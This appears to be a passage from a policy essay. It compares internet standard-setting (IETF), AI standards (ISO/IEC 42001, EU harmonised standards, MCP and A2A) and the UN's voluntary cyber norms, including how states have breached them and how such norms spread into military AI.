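The case for private standard-setting is that it gives decisions to people who understand them and makes those people justify their choices. Resnick's second example shows how the IETF can resist a company that floods a mailing list with its own staff. But Resnick wrote the document because these habits were slipping. Chairs were treating hums as votes, some objectors gave up from exhaustion, and others made deals to accept flaws in each other's proposals. Relying on running code also has a weakness. In *Re: Last Call* (2013), a mailing-list exchange about Resnick's draft,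 one participant interpreted the motto as rough consensus "of those with running code". Another replied that people could game this by writing barely usable software and claiming to have won the argument. A firm with many programmers can do that more easily than a university or a charity.

### Compatibility and safety with numbers

The IETF can do without enforcement because its standards usually solve coordination problems. Suppose two firms each gain 3 if they use the same protocol and 0 if they don't. Once both use it, a firm that switches on its own drops from 3 to 0, so neither has to be forced to stay. They may still disagree about which protocol to choose. If one firm's design would give it 4 and its rival 2, the rival will argue for a different design, but it would still rather accept 2 than get 0 by refusing.

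Now suppose the standard is a safety test that costs a firm 2 to run. Each test gives both firms 1.5, perhaps by preventing an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. If both firms test, each receives 3 and pays 2, for a net gain of 1. The table shows one firm's net gain in each case.

| | The other firm tests | The other firm skips |
|---|---|---|
| This firm tests | 1 | −0.5 |
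| This firm skips | 1.5 | 0 |

Each firm does better by 0.5 if it skips the test, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore skip it and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had tested. This is true even if they completely agree that the test is a good one.

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, makes the same distinction, which he takes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. He calls the first kind "network standards" and the second "enforced standards". An enforced standard needs one institution to write it and another to make it worth following. In the example, a fine of more than 0.5 for skipping the test would be enough. So would a certificate that brought a firm more than 0.5 in extra business, if firms that skipped the test couldn't get one.

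The problem is less severe if a firm would gain more than 2 from its own test, for instance because it fears a lawsuit, since it would then test unprompted. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly might also keep testing on their own. If each stops testing for good once the other has skipped a test, a firm that skips gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in every later round. Skipping is then worthwhile only if the firm values each round at less than a third of the one before. But this only works if each firm can see whether the other really tested.

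In 2000 the IETF published advice, known as BCP 38, that network operators should block outgoing traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's networks. The operator pays for the filter but it mostly protects others, and two decades later a sizeable minority of networks still let such traffic out. Engineers can therefore develop a good AI safety test the way the IETF develops standards, but they can't rely on the last step of that process, market adoption, to make companies run it.

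### Cihon's case for AI standards

Cihon wrote his report as a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In it he cites Dafoe's research agenda and thanks Dafoe for comments. A year earlier he had co-written a master's thesis at Cambridge on how to get firms to adopt the EU's cybersecurity certificates. He cites that thesis in the report on how standards can reduce a firm's legal liability and insurance costs, so in this case there is documentary evidence of ideas moving from cyber policy to AI.

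However, he looked to bodies already developing AI standards rather than proposing an IETF for AI. These were a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the engineers' association IEEE. He set the ITU aside because its scope had historically been narrower. ISO standards seemed more promising because governments already wrote them into regulations. World Trade Organization rules also require members to use international standards where suitable ones exist, and large companies impose standards on their suppliers.

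Cihon's cybersecurity precedent was ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. By 2017 firms in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for it. Cihon classes ISO 27001 as a network standard, one that firms adopt because it makes them easier to do business with, so its spread is weak evidence that firms would accept a standard against their own interest. His better evidence is ISO 14001, on environmental management, for which firms held more than 360,000 certificates in 2017. Certification could cost over $100,000 per facility, but firms sought it because it improved their reputation with regulators. Cihon concedes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

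Cihon expected research to be the hardest area to standardise, because trade rules and customers act on products, not research. He thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to appear without a deliberate effort by the field. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that fed into ISO's AI work, and none sat on the British one.

Four research and advocacy groups (FHI, FLI, CFI and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity) also cited Cihon in a comment to the American standards agency NIST, warning that market demand understates the need for safety standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cited his 2019 report for the claim that international standards work had concentrated on market efficiency and ethics.

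Cihon also warned that AI standards might become as politicised as those for 5G networks, where companies fought to have their patents included. By one estimate he cites, the American firm Qualcomm held about 15% of 5G patents and Chinese firms about 10%. China has since pursued AI standards energetically. In November 2026 the Beijing News (新京报, 2026) reported an official's statement that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led international standard on data quality as a reference for assessing compliance. China also plans to translate 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages.

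### Europe's late standards

ISO and IEC have since published ISO/IEC 42001, which Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* describes as the standard for AI management systems. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. The EU's AI Act instead sets requirements for "high-risk" systems themselves, such as AI used as a safety component of a product, and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". A firm that follows one of these standards is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. In the two-firm example, the Act penalises skipping, and firms can follow the standard to avoid the penalty.

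The EU has legislated in this way since 1985, before the IETF first met, so it did not borrow the approach from the internet. The European Commission requests a standard, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the private bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes it. The Commission then reviews the text and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives August 2026 as the new deadline, but most of the standards were still unfinished by then. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028, partly because the standards were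 missing. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It instead points their developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

In *What happened*, Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international work did not cover. To speed up this slow process, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that if a draft did well in public consultation, the committee could skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next edition. They called the measure exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By Resnick's test, a text with unanswered objections has no consensus, so in this case private standard-setting did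 not fully follow its own method.

Critics also object to who writes the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies were drafting the rules for their own products. It identified 143 participants in JTC 21. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, puts the industry share at 55%, including consultancies. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. The count may be incomplete, since the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts. An industry majority also doesn't prove that industry employees weakened the standards.

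It is hard to check whether they did. In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the group said that the committee's membership and minutes were not public. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based". Seven Commission officials observe the committee, but none of them draft standards. The Commission's digital department had told the campaigners that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The IETF, by contrast, holds its debates on public mailing lists.

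The secrecy matters more because harmonised standards have legal effect. Companies can ignore a poor internet protocol, but a poor harmonised standard could let an unsafe system pass as lawful. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports a proposal to divide the work between two tracks. Its proponents think the present system does well at making products compatible and at basic health and safety, but they want a second track in which the Commission presides over the drafting.

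### The Frontier Model Forum and standards for AI agents

Four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and develop good safety practices for their most capable models. It resembles the IETF in that the people who build the technology write the guidance, but only companies can be members, and the forum can't make them follow its guidance. Compliance is most likely to come from repeated dealings between members, as in the repeated version of the two-firm game. A few companies that meet often may hold each other to the guidance, provided they can see what testing the others do.

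Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, has followed the internet's pattern much more closely. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect an AI model to outside tools and data. OpenAI, a direct competitor, voluntarily adopted it within months. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different suppliers pass tasks to each other. In 2025 Anthropic and Google both gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. This fits the model's prediction of how firms will treat a network standard.

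MCP also shows the limits of such a standard. Its designers tell developers to get a user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but acknowledge that the protocol can't enforce this. Two agents can follow the protocol correctly while exchanging a harmful instruction.

Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols and works for Google, and Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson call for an "IETF for AI" in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM. They argue that the internet's protocols beat OSI because they were simple and anyone could use them, and that agents need a similar common language. The comparison is well founded for agents that need to communicate. They also expect such a body to help "scale AI responsibly", which is harder because a developer can make its agents fully compatible and still skip the safety tests.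 NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, covers both interoperability and security, so its results in each area may depend on different incentives.

| Standard or project | Main purpose | Why a company would follow it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | Compatibility | Its products work with everyone else's |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Safety, through management procedures | Customers may ask for a certificate |
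| EU harmonised standards | Safety and legal compliance | Easier proof that it has obeyed the AI Act |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Safety | Reputation and pressure from other members |
| NIST's agent initiative | Both | Compatibility for one part; customers or regulators for the other |

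## Voluntary norms agreed at the United Nations, and whether states kept them

A government that promises not to attack foreign power grids limits its own options mostly for the benefit of others, much as a firm pays for a safety test that mostly benefits others. Diplomats at the UN have sought such promises for more than two decades, and in 2015 they agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Researchers still disagree about whether the norms have changed how states behave.

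### The six expert groups

Russia raised the subject at the UN in 1998. After several attempts to find a venue, the General Assembly gave it to the first of six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). The five permanent members of the Security Council had seats on every group, and the UN's disarmament office led the selection of the other members, according to *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025). The groups met in private and published no summaries of their meetings.

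| Group | Member states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15 | No report |
| 2009–10 | 15 | A short report recommending more dialogue and confidence-building measures |
| 2012–13 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | 25 | No report |
| 2019–21 | 25 | Guidance on how to carry out the norms |

A group could publish only what every expert accepted, so one government could remove a sentence or block a whole report. *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (Tiirmaa-Klaar, 2021), by Estonia's expert on the last group, gives an example from 2015. One expert argued that citing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, would legitimise the military use of cyberspace. The group therefore listed four principles of that law (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction)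 without naming the law itself. *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the objection to Russia and China. It adds that some Western powers didn't mind the omission, because it left them freer to act.

Companies had no part in the negotiations. The same commentary describes a dinner in 2013 at which an American technology company invited the negotiators to speak, but none did and the dinner soon ended.

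RUSI's commentator blames American opposition for the first group's failure, whereas Tiirmaa-Klaar writes that the permanent members of the Security Council could not agree on a direction and that few other governments were interested. Interest grew after 2007, when three weeks of cyberattacks overwhelmed Estonian banks, media and government websites during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. Similar attacks hit Georgia during its war with Russia the following year.

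In 2013 the third group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. It derived duties from this, including that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts and should try to stop others from using their territory for unlawful purposes. The agreement left open how the law applies to specific acts, such as whether wiping a ministry's computers counts as a use of force.

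### The eleven norms of 2015

The fourth group set out the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). They fall into five types.

| Type | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts |
| | Not intentionally damage or disable critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
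| | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks |
| Protection | Defend their own critical infrastructure |
| | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| | Encourage people to report security flaws, and share remedies |
| Cooperation | Work together to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices |
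| | Exchange information and help prosecute terrorists and criminals |
| | Respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Caution | Consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to attribute |
| Rights | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |

Most governments have their own reasons to follow many of these norms. The norms in the first three rows are the most likely to be inconvenient, since a state that follows them must forgo certain attacks and act against hackers it might prefer to tolerate. The experts also wrote that the norms do not restrict anything that international law allows. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called by consensus on all member states to be guided by the report.

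### The breakdown of 2017 and the two rival processes

The fifth group was supposed to recommend ways of carrying out the norms, but it broke up in June 2017 without a report. Marconi and Greco say the most contentious issue was the right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. If that right applies in cyberspace, a state that suffers a serious enough cyberattack may lawfully respond with force. Some governments feared that saying so would give the strongest powers a licence to retaliate.

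Tiirmaa-Klaar puts more weight on how Russian interference in the 2016 American election damaged relations between the major powers. She thinks the groups succeeded when tensions were low or when the powers had some other reason to agree. Low tension can't explain the groups' success in 2015, since Russia had annexed Crimea the year before. Her second condition fits more cases, but it is so broad that almost any success would satisfy it.

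In 2018 the United States and Russia each proposed a way to continue the talks, and the General Assembly adopted both. The American resolution created a sixth expert group, and the Russian one created the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which every member state could join. Russian diplomats presented the OEWG as an alternative to "club agreements" among a few countries. Western governments suspected that Russia wanted a larger meeting where it could renegotiate the norms and push for a treaty.

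Tiirmaa-Klaar recalls that when the OEWG first met in September 2019, most of the newcomers said they would build on what the expert groups had already agreed. The OEWG adopted a report by consensus in March 2021, and the expert group did the same in May. Marconi and Greco point out that governments wanted an agreement before the American and Russian presidents met in Geneva that June.

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) explains what the norms mean in practice. If a state hears from another that an attack is coming from its territory, it should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps to stop the attack. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting the accusation, and the state is not expected to monitor everything that happens on its networks. The report also names international humanitarian law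 this time, noting that it applies only in armed conflict. The experts' governments gave their fuller views on international law in a separate document, so that disagreement about them would be less likely to block the report.

### From the working group to a permanent forum

A second OEWG held eleven sessions between 2021 and July 2025. Its most practical result was a global directory of contacts. Each state can nominate diplomats and technical specialists for other states to reach after an incident. The UN launched the directory in May 2024 and tests it every six months by messaging the contacts. The group also agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures.

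The UN's open-ended working group failed to agree on a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms. Allison Pytlak writes in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* that the checklist had wide support but was not adopted because of a compromise over language on new norms. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states left the checklist for the next forum to finish.

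Governments disagreed about how that forum should work. Interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* explains that France and the EU wanted working groups to help states carry out the existing norms, Russia wanted to make the OEWG permanent, with plenary sessions only, and China suggested a mixture of the two. In 2022, a General Assembly committee had approved a resolution supporting the French plan by 157 votes to 6, with Russia and China among the six against. But the OEWG worked by consensus, so a majority could not decide the forum's design.

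The result was the Global Mechanism, which has an annual plenary, two working groups and a review conference every fifth year. The European think tank interface considers its structure a notable success for the Western side. Marconi and Greco found that an earlier draft by the chair shared most of its elements with Russia's proposal. Both descriptions are plausible, because the working groups came from the French plan and the rule that all decisions require consensus among states suited Russia.

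*Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarises the mechanism's first plenary in July 2026. Delegates approved agendas for two years. Australia and Egypt will lead the working group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the one on strengthening countries' ability to protect it. Nicaragua, Venezuela and others objected that the chair had chosen these leaders without a formal decision by all states. Other delegations complained about the exclusion of outside organisations. Governments had blocked 50 of 92 applicants, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

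The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project, sees a chance to connect cybersecurity and AI governance, but some delegations at the plenary asked the forum not to duplicate AI talks held elsewhere. The project also notes that making the forum permanent has a drawback, because it has no deadline for agreement, while the earlier groups had to agree before their mandates ran out.

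### Who wants binding rules

Russia considers the voluntary framework inadequate and wants a treaty with enforcement mechanisms. The United States and the EU reply that international law already binds states and that governments should concentrate on applying it. Western governments also fear that a treaty on Russian terms would legitimise censorship.

China's position is more complex than Russia's because it supports carrying out the existing norms but also wants new ones and, eventually, binding commitments that give more weight to sovereignty. China Radio International reported that China presented a position paper at the July 2026 plenary that added "digital sovereignty" to its older principle of cyber sovereignty.

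Countries outside both camps don't vote as a bloc. South Africa supports developing binding obligations. Indonesia favours a rules-based international regime but also sees value in voluntary norms. India has backed both American and Russian proposals. *Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground* (Devanny and Laudrain, 2026) argues that Brazil, India and South Africa act on their own domestic politics and development goals, and that Western governments should therefore offer them practical benefits instead of trying to win them over to a set of norms.

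Marconi and Greco describe developing countries as mostly neutral or passive in these talks, but they rely on a study from 2014. The number of statements by African states rose notably during the last sessions of the second OEWG, according to a count by interface.

Neither side has changed the agreed text much. The experts noted in 2021 that states might develop binding obligations in future, "if appropriate", and states used the same phrase in 2025.

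### What happened when states attacked

The clearest breach came on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms. Intruders took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. Another attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. Power networks are critical infrastructure, and the damage was deliberate. However, the norms may not have applied, because Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict in the Donbas and Tiirmaa-Klaar describes the norms as rules for peacetime. Russia denied involvement. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these attacks and others, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

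NotPetya struck in June 2017, days after the fifth expert group broke up. The malware entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread to foreign companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. The norm on critical infrastructure covers the harm in Ukraine fairly well but the harm abroad less well, because it forbids only intentional damage and the attackers may not have meant the malware to spread so far. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions in March.

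The SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, also used a software update. Hackers hid a back door in a network management program, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers used it to spy on far fewer of them, including several American government departments. One of the norms asks states to try to prevent hidden functions of this kind. But the purpose was espionage, which no norm forbids and UN negotiators routinely leave out of their talks. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Six weeks later, American and Russian experts accepted the sixth group's report, which included advice on keeping supply chains secure.

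Pre-positioning, which means planting access in a network for later use, falls into a similar gap. In February 2025 the American delegate told the OEWG that China had done this in critical infrastructure in the United States and around the world. China's delegate asked in response whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same. Dormant access doesn't damage or disable anything, so a state can prepare to switch off a power grid without clearly breaking the norm against damaging or disabling one. RUSI's *UN Norms* proposes a new peacetime norm to close this gap.

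In 2022 the criminal ransomware gang Conti crippled government ministries in Costa Rica, and the president declared a national emergency. Conti was Russian-speaking, so the relevant norm is the one against states letting others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts". That is a legal term for breaches of international law by states, and a gang's extortion may not qualify unless a state is behind it. The attack led states at the UN to add ransomware to their list of threats in 2023. Louise Marie Hurel, another of the experts in RUSI's collection, regards this as recognition that ransomware can endanger international peace and security.

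Any penalties in these cases came from individual governments or from the EU, which in July 2020 sanctioned a Russian military intelligence unit over NotPetya and the attacks on the Ukrainian grid. The UN process has no procedure for judging whether a state has broken a norm.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

Outsiders usually don't find out when a government decides against an attack. Even if they did, they would have to show that it held back because of the norm, rather than because it feared retaliation or wanted to save its access to the target's systems for a war.

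Governments also hide the attacks they carry out, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to the number of real ones. Suppose states carry out 100 attacks on infrastructure in a year and investigators discover a tenth of them, so the public hears of 10. If a norm then persuades states to drop 20 of the attacks, while better detection raises the share discovered to a fifth, the public hears of 16. Known attacks have risen by 60% although real attacks have fallen by 20%. Known attacks can also fall while real attacks rise, if attackers get better at hiding.

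The wording adds another problem. To show that a state broke the norm on critical infrastructure, an accuser has to establish all of the following:

- the state carried out the operation or knowingly supported it;
- the operation damaged the infrastructure or impaired its use in providing services to the public;
- any damage was intentional;
- the infrastructure was critical, which each state decides for itself;
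- the operation broke the state's obligations under international law.

Because of the last condition, the norm forbids only what the law already forbids, and governments disagree about how the law applies. Many of the other norms contain similar qualifications, such as "reasonable steps", "appropriate measures" and "should consider". These phrases helped 20 governments agree, but they also make it easier for a state accused of a breach to deny it.

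It should be easier to measure whether states carry out their positive duties, because anyone can see whether a country has an emergency response team or a policy on reporting security flaws, but reporting is still voluntary. The unfinished checklist would help a little, though RUSI's commentator thinks it sets a low standard, with steps as basic as acknowledging a message.

### A shared vocabulary or too many cheers

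Hurel thinks critics of the UN misunderstand how diplomacy makes progress, though she accepts that the UN can look slow and even naive to people who deal with attacks every day. Negotiators try to get a phrase into an agreed text and then refer back to it in later texts, until it becomes the accepted starting point. France and Czechia have both cited the norms when publicly blaming another state for an attack. Without the norms, they would have had to argue from general legal principles whose application to cyberspace is still disputed. Other contributors to the RUSI collection also count the contact directory and the permanent forum as achievements. Christina Rupp values the single forum because it avoids a return to the rival processes of 2019 to 2021.

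Joe Devanny of King's College London argues in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025) that the celebrations in July 2025 were out of proportion to the results. He describes the eleven norms as mostly obvious statements of prudent behaviour, and says that states flout the prohibitions so routinely that the violations may undermine confidence in the whole exercise. Public blame doesn't seem to deter them. He also argues that governments are divided internally, so diplomats may sincerely agree to a norm while their country's military and intelligence agencies carry on as before. In his view the best results have come from helping countries improve their defences, but the United States and Britain are now cutting their budgets for that work. He would put more effort into imposing consequences on states that misbehave.

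Devanny's evidence on the prohibitions does not fully support his conclusion. He points to the growth of cybercrime and of pre-positioning, but neither clearly breaches the norms as worded, and he gives no example of an attack on an emergency response team. Better wording might therefore help in some cases, but it would not have helped in the case of the Ukrainian grid, where the norm was clear enough and Russia suffered no penalty under the UN process.

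RUSI's *UN Norms* calls 2015 the "high-water mark" of the negotiations. States have discussed several new norms since then but adopted none. They had reached agreement partly by leaving out crime, espionage and warfare, the subjects that mattered most. The commentary also questions the value of confidence-building measures among all UN members, since most of them are unlikely ever to attack each other in cyberspace. The Cold War measures reassured the United States and the Soviet Union, actual opponents who feared a nuclear war, and cyberattacks have not caused that level of fear.

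The judgement about 2015 is right about the norms but a little harsh on the rest. The 2021 guidance, the explicit mention of humanitarian law and the contact directory all came after 2015. They are modest additions for ten years of work, and they mostly help states that already want to cooperate.

Hurel and Devanny are partly judging different things. Hurel asks whether diplomats produced texts that others can build on, which they did, while Devanny asks whether states stopped attacking each other. There is little sign in the known cases that states stopped, although those cases can't show how many attacks governments considered and then dropped.

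## How norms spread, and their move into military AI

Groups of no more than 25 governments negotiated the UN's cyber norms, and all member states have since reaffirmed them (Digital Watch, *UN Cyber norms*). Political scientists study why governments accept a norm separately from whether they obey it. They call the spread of a norm from its first promoters to other states or organisations norm diffusion. Researchers have applied this theory directly to military AI. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) uses it to assess the rules that governments have proposed so far.

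### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account, which divides the spread of a norm into three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", usually backed by an organisation, try to change what counts as proper behaviour. One of the paper's examples is Henry Dunant, who helped found the Red Cross after seeing the wounded left on the battlefield of Solferino in 1859. If the entrepreneurs persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which other states adopt it for the sake of their reputation, even without domestic pressure. Finally, officials, lawyers and soldiers follow the norm out of habit and few people argue about it.

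Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly (a "cascade") until about a third of the world's states have accepted it. By May 1997 about 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Which states join also matters, because a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. For the landmine ban, only countries that had made mines, such as France and Britain, were critical. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, so a cascade doesn't need every critical state.

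Finnemore and Sikkink drew the theory largely from norms that had succeeded, such as votes for women and the laws of war, so promoters of new norms can't use it to judge how often campaigns fail. Norms that have become habit, the theory's third stage, are also less secure than the theory implies. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

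### Framing, groups and the three routes to acceptance

*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) applied this research to cyberspace. It defines a norm as a shared expectation about the proper behavior of actors with a given identity. Anyone promoting a norm therefore has to decide who it applies to, what they should do, why that is proper, and who will expect it of them. *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2022) uses the same definition to distinguish norms from law.

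Their article opens with a dispute over framing. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to bypass the security features of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI presented the case as being about one phone in a terrorism investigation, while Apple presented it as being about the security of every iPhone owner, and each framing made a different norm seem obvious.

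The choice of group matters because governments care more about some groups' opinions than others'. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, observes that states which identify with the UN are somewhat influenced by its processes, and may be much less influenced by those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security body that includes Russia and China. Those promoting a norm can use this influence, but a norm that suits one group may put off another.

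Finnemore and Hollis also stress that norms are a process, and that people go on disputing and reinterpreting a text after it is signed. Finnemore warned in 2011 that working through norms was more like managing a chronic illness than curing one (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Promoters have three tools, which leave a government with different reasons to comply:

- **Incentives** change what the behaviour costs. In 2015 American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to give its own firms a commercial advantage, and G20 leaders endorsed the rule in November.
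- **Persuasion** changes what a government thinks is right or in its interest. A diplomat might convince a country that attacks on the domain name system would hurt it as much as anyone.
- **Socialisation** works through membership. A government goes along because its allies or neighbours have, and it wants to stay in good standing with them.

Healey and Maurer (2016), in *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict*, thought 2015 could be called the year of global cyber norms. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise not to hack for commercial gain. A norm that a government accepts under threat is likely to last only as long as the threat is credible, but at signing, observers can't tell it from a norm the government believes in.

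Regional groups have since tried to put the accepted norms into practice. *How the EU Implements the UN Cyber Norms*, published by interface, reports that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a checklist in 2025 and that the African Union is writing guidelines, though states' progress remains uneven.

States can also accept a norm in name only. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm to improve its reputation or get into a discussion, without changing what it does. Other states interpret a norm so broadly that it permits their existing conduct, or break it and describe the breach as compliance. Open disagreement about a norm's meaning is better in one respect, because both sides have to say what they think it requires. Summaries can also add requirements to the agreed norms. Digital Watch's summary of the eleven UN norms includes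 refraining from cyber espionage and electoral interference, neither of which is in the 2015 text.

### Companies and commissions campaign for cyber norms

On 14 February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on governments to negotiate a "Digital Geneva Convention". The 1949 Geneva Conventions protect civilians in war, and Smith wanted a treaty to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime. Governments would agree not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, to report security flaws to manufacturers instead of keeping them for later use, and to limit the development and spread of cyber weapons. An independent organisation, which Smith compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible.

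The name of Microsoft's proposed Digital Geneva Convention drew on the moral standing of the Red Cross, but the treaty would also have protected Microsoft's own products and customers. No government opened negotiations on it. Western governments opposed any new treaty, and Russia wanted its own.

Microsoft then turned to other companies, and in April 2018 it and 33 others signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect their customers everywhere and not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses. The signatories included Facebook, Cisco and Oracle. Apple, Amazon and Google did not join at the launch. No Chinese or Russian company joined then either, so the accord was weakest in the countries whose governments most worried its drafters.

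The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts supported by the Dutch government, took a third approach and wrote eight norms of its own between 2017 and 2019. The best known is that states and others should not damage the "public core" of the internet, meaning essentials such as routing and the domain name system. Others covered election systems, tampering with products and hijacking people's devices for attacks. Governments didn't have to sign the norms, so they could ignore them without formally refusing. Sweijs and Romansky note that this also let governments embrace some norms and reject others.

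Part of the public-core norm reached the UN. In 2021 governments there recognised the technical infrastructure essential to the internet's "general availability or integrity" as something to protect, in wording that closely follows the commission's. The shared wording is better evidence that the norm spread than a list of signatures, because a reader can trace the phrase from one text to the other, but it is evidence only about the texts.

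France brought the different kinds of promoter together in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Macron launched on 12 November 2018. Supporters endorsed nine principles, including protecting elections and the public core of the internet, preventing the spread of malicious tools, and stopping companies from hacking back at their attackers. More than 50 states and several hundred companies and organisations backed it. Russia and China did not, and the United States joined only three years later. Microsoft helped promote the call, which drew far more governments than Microsoft's own treaty proposal had. The call also required much less of them, since supporters took on no legal duty and nobody would check whether they followed the principles.

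### From The Hague to Geneva

National principles for military AI came first. Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* traces them from France in 2019 through the United States and Australia in 2020, NATO and the EU in 2021, and Britain and Switzerland in 2022, and finds them relatively similar. This similarity looks like socialisation among allies, though armed forces with similar legal advisers could have reached similar conclusions independently.

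In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 states, including China and the United States, endorsed a short call to action. Israel attended but didn't endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia. At the same summit the United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the version it opened for endorsement that November, states should review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems throughout their lives. They should also train personnel not to trust a machine's output too readily, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *The Monthly Roundup with Dr Gatra Priyandita* puts the number of states that endorsed the declaration in 2023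 at 47.

The February draft included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version did not. The commitment returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle bilaterally, although China had not endorsed the Blueprint. A norm can thus drop out of one text, reappear in another and gain a critical state's support by a separate route, which is much less orderly than a three-stage progression.

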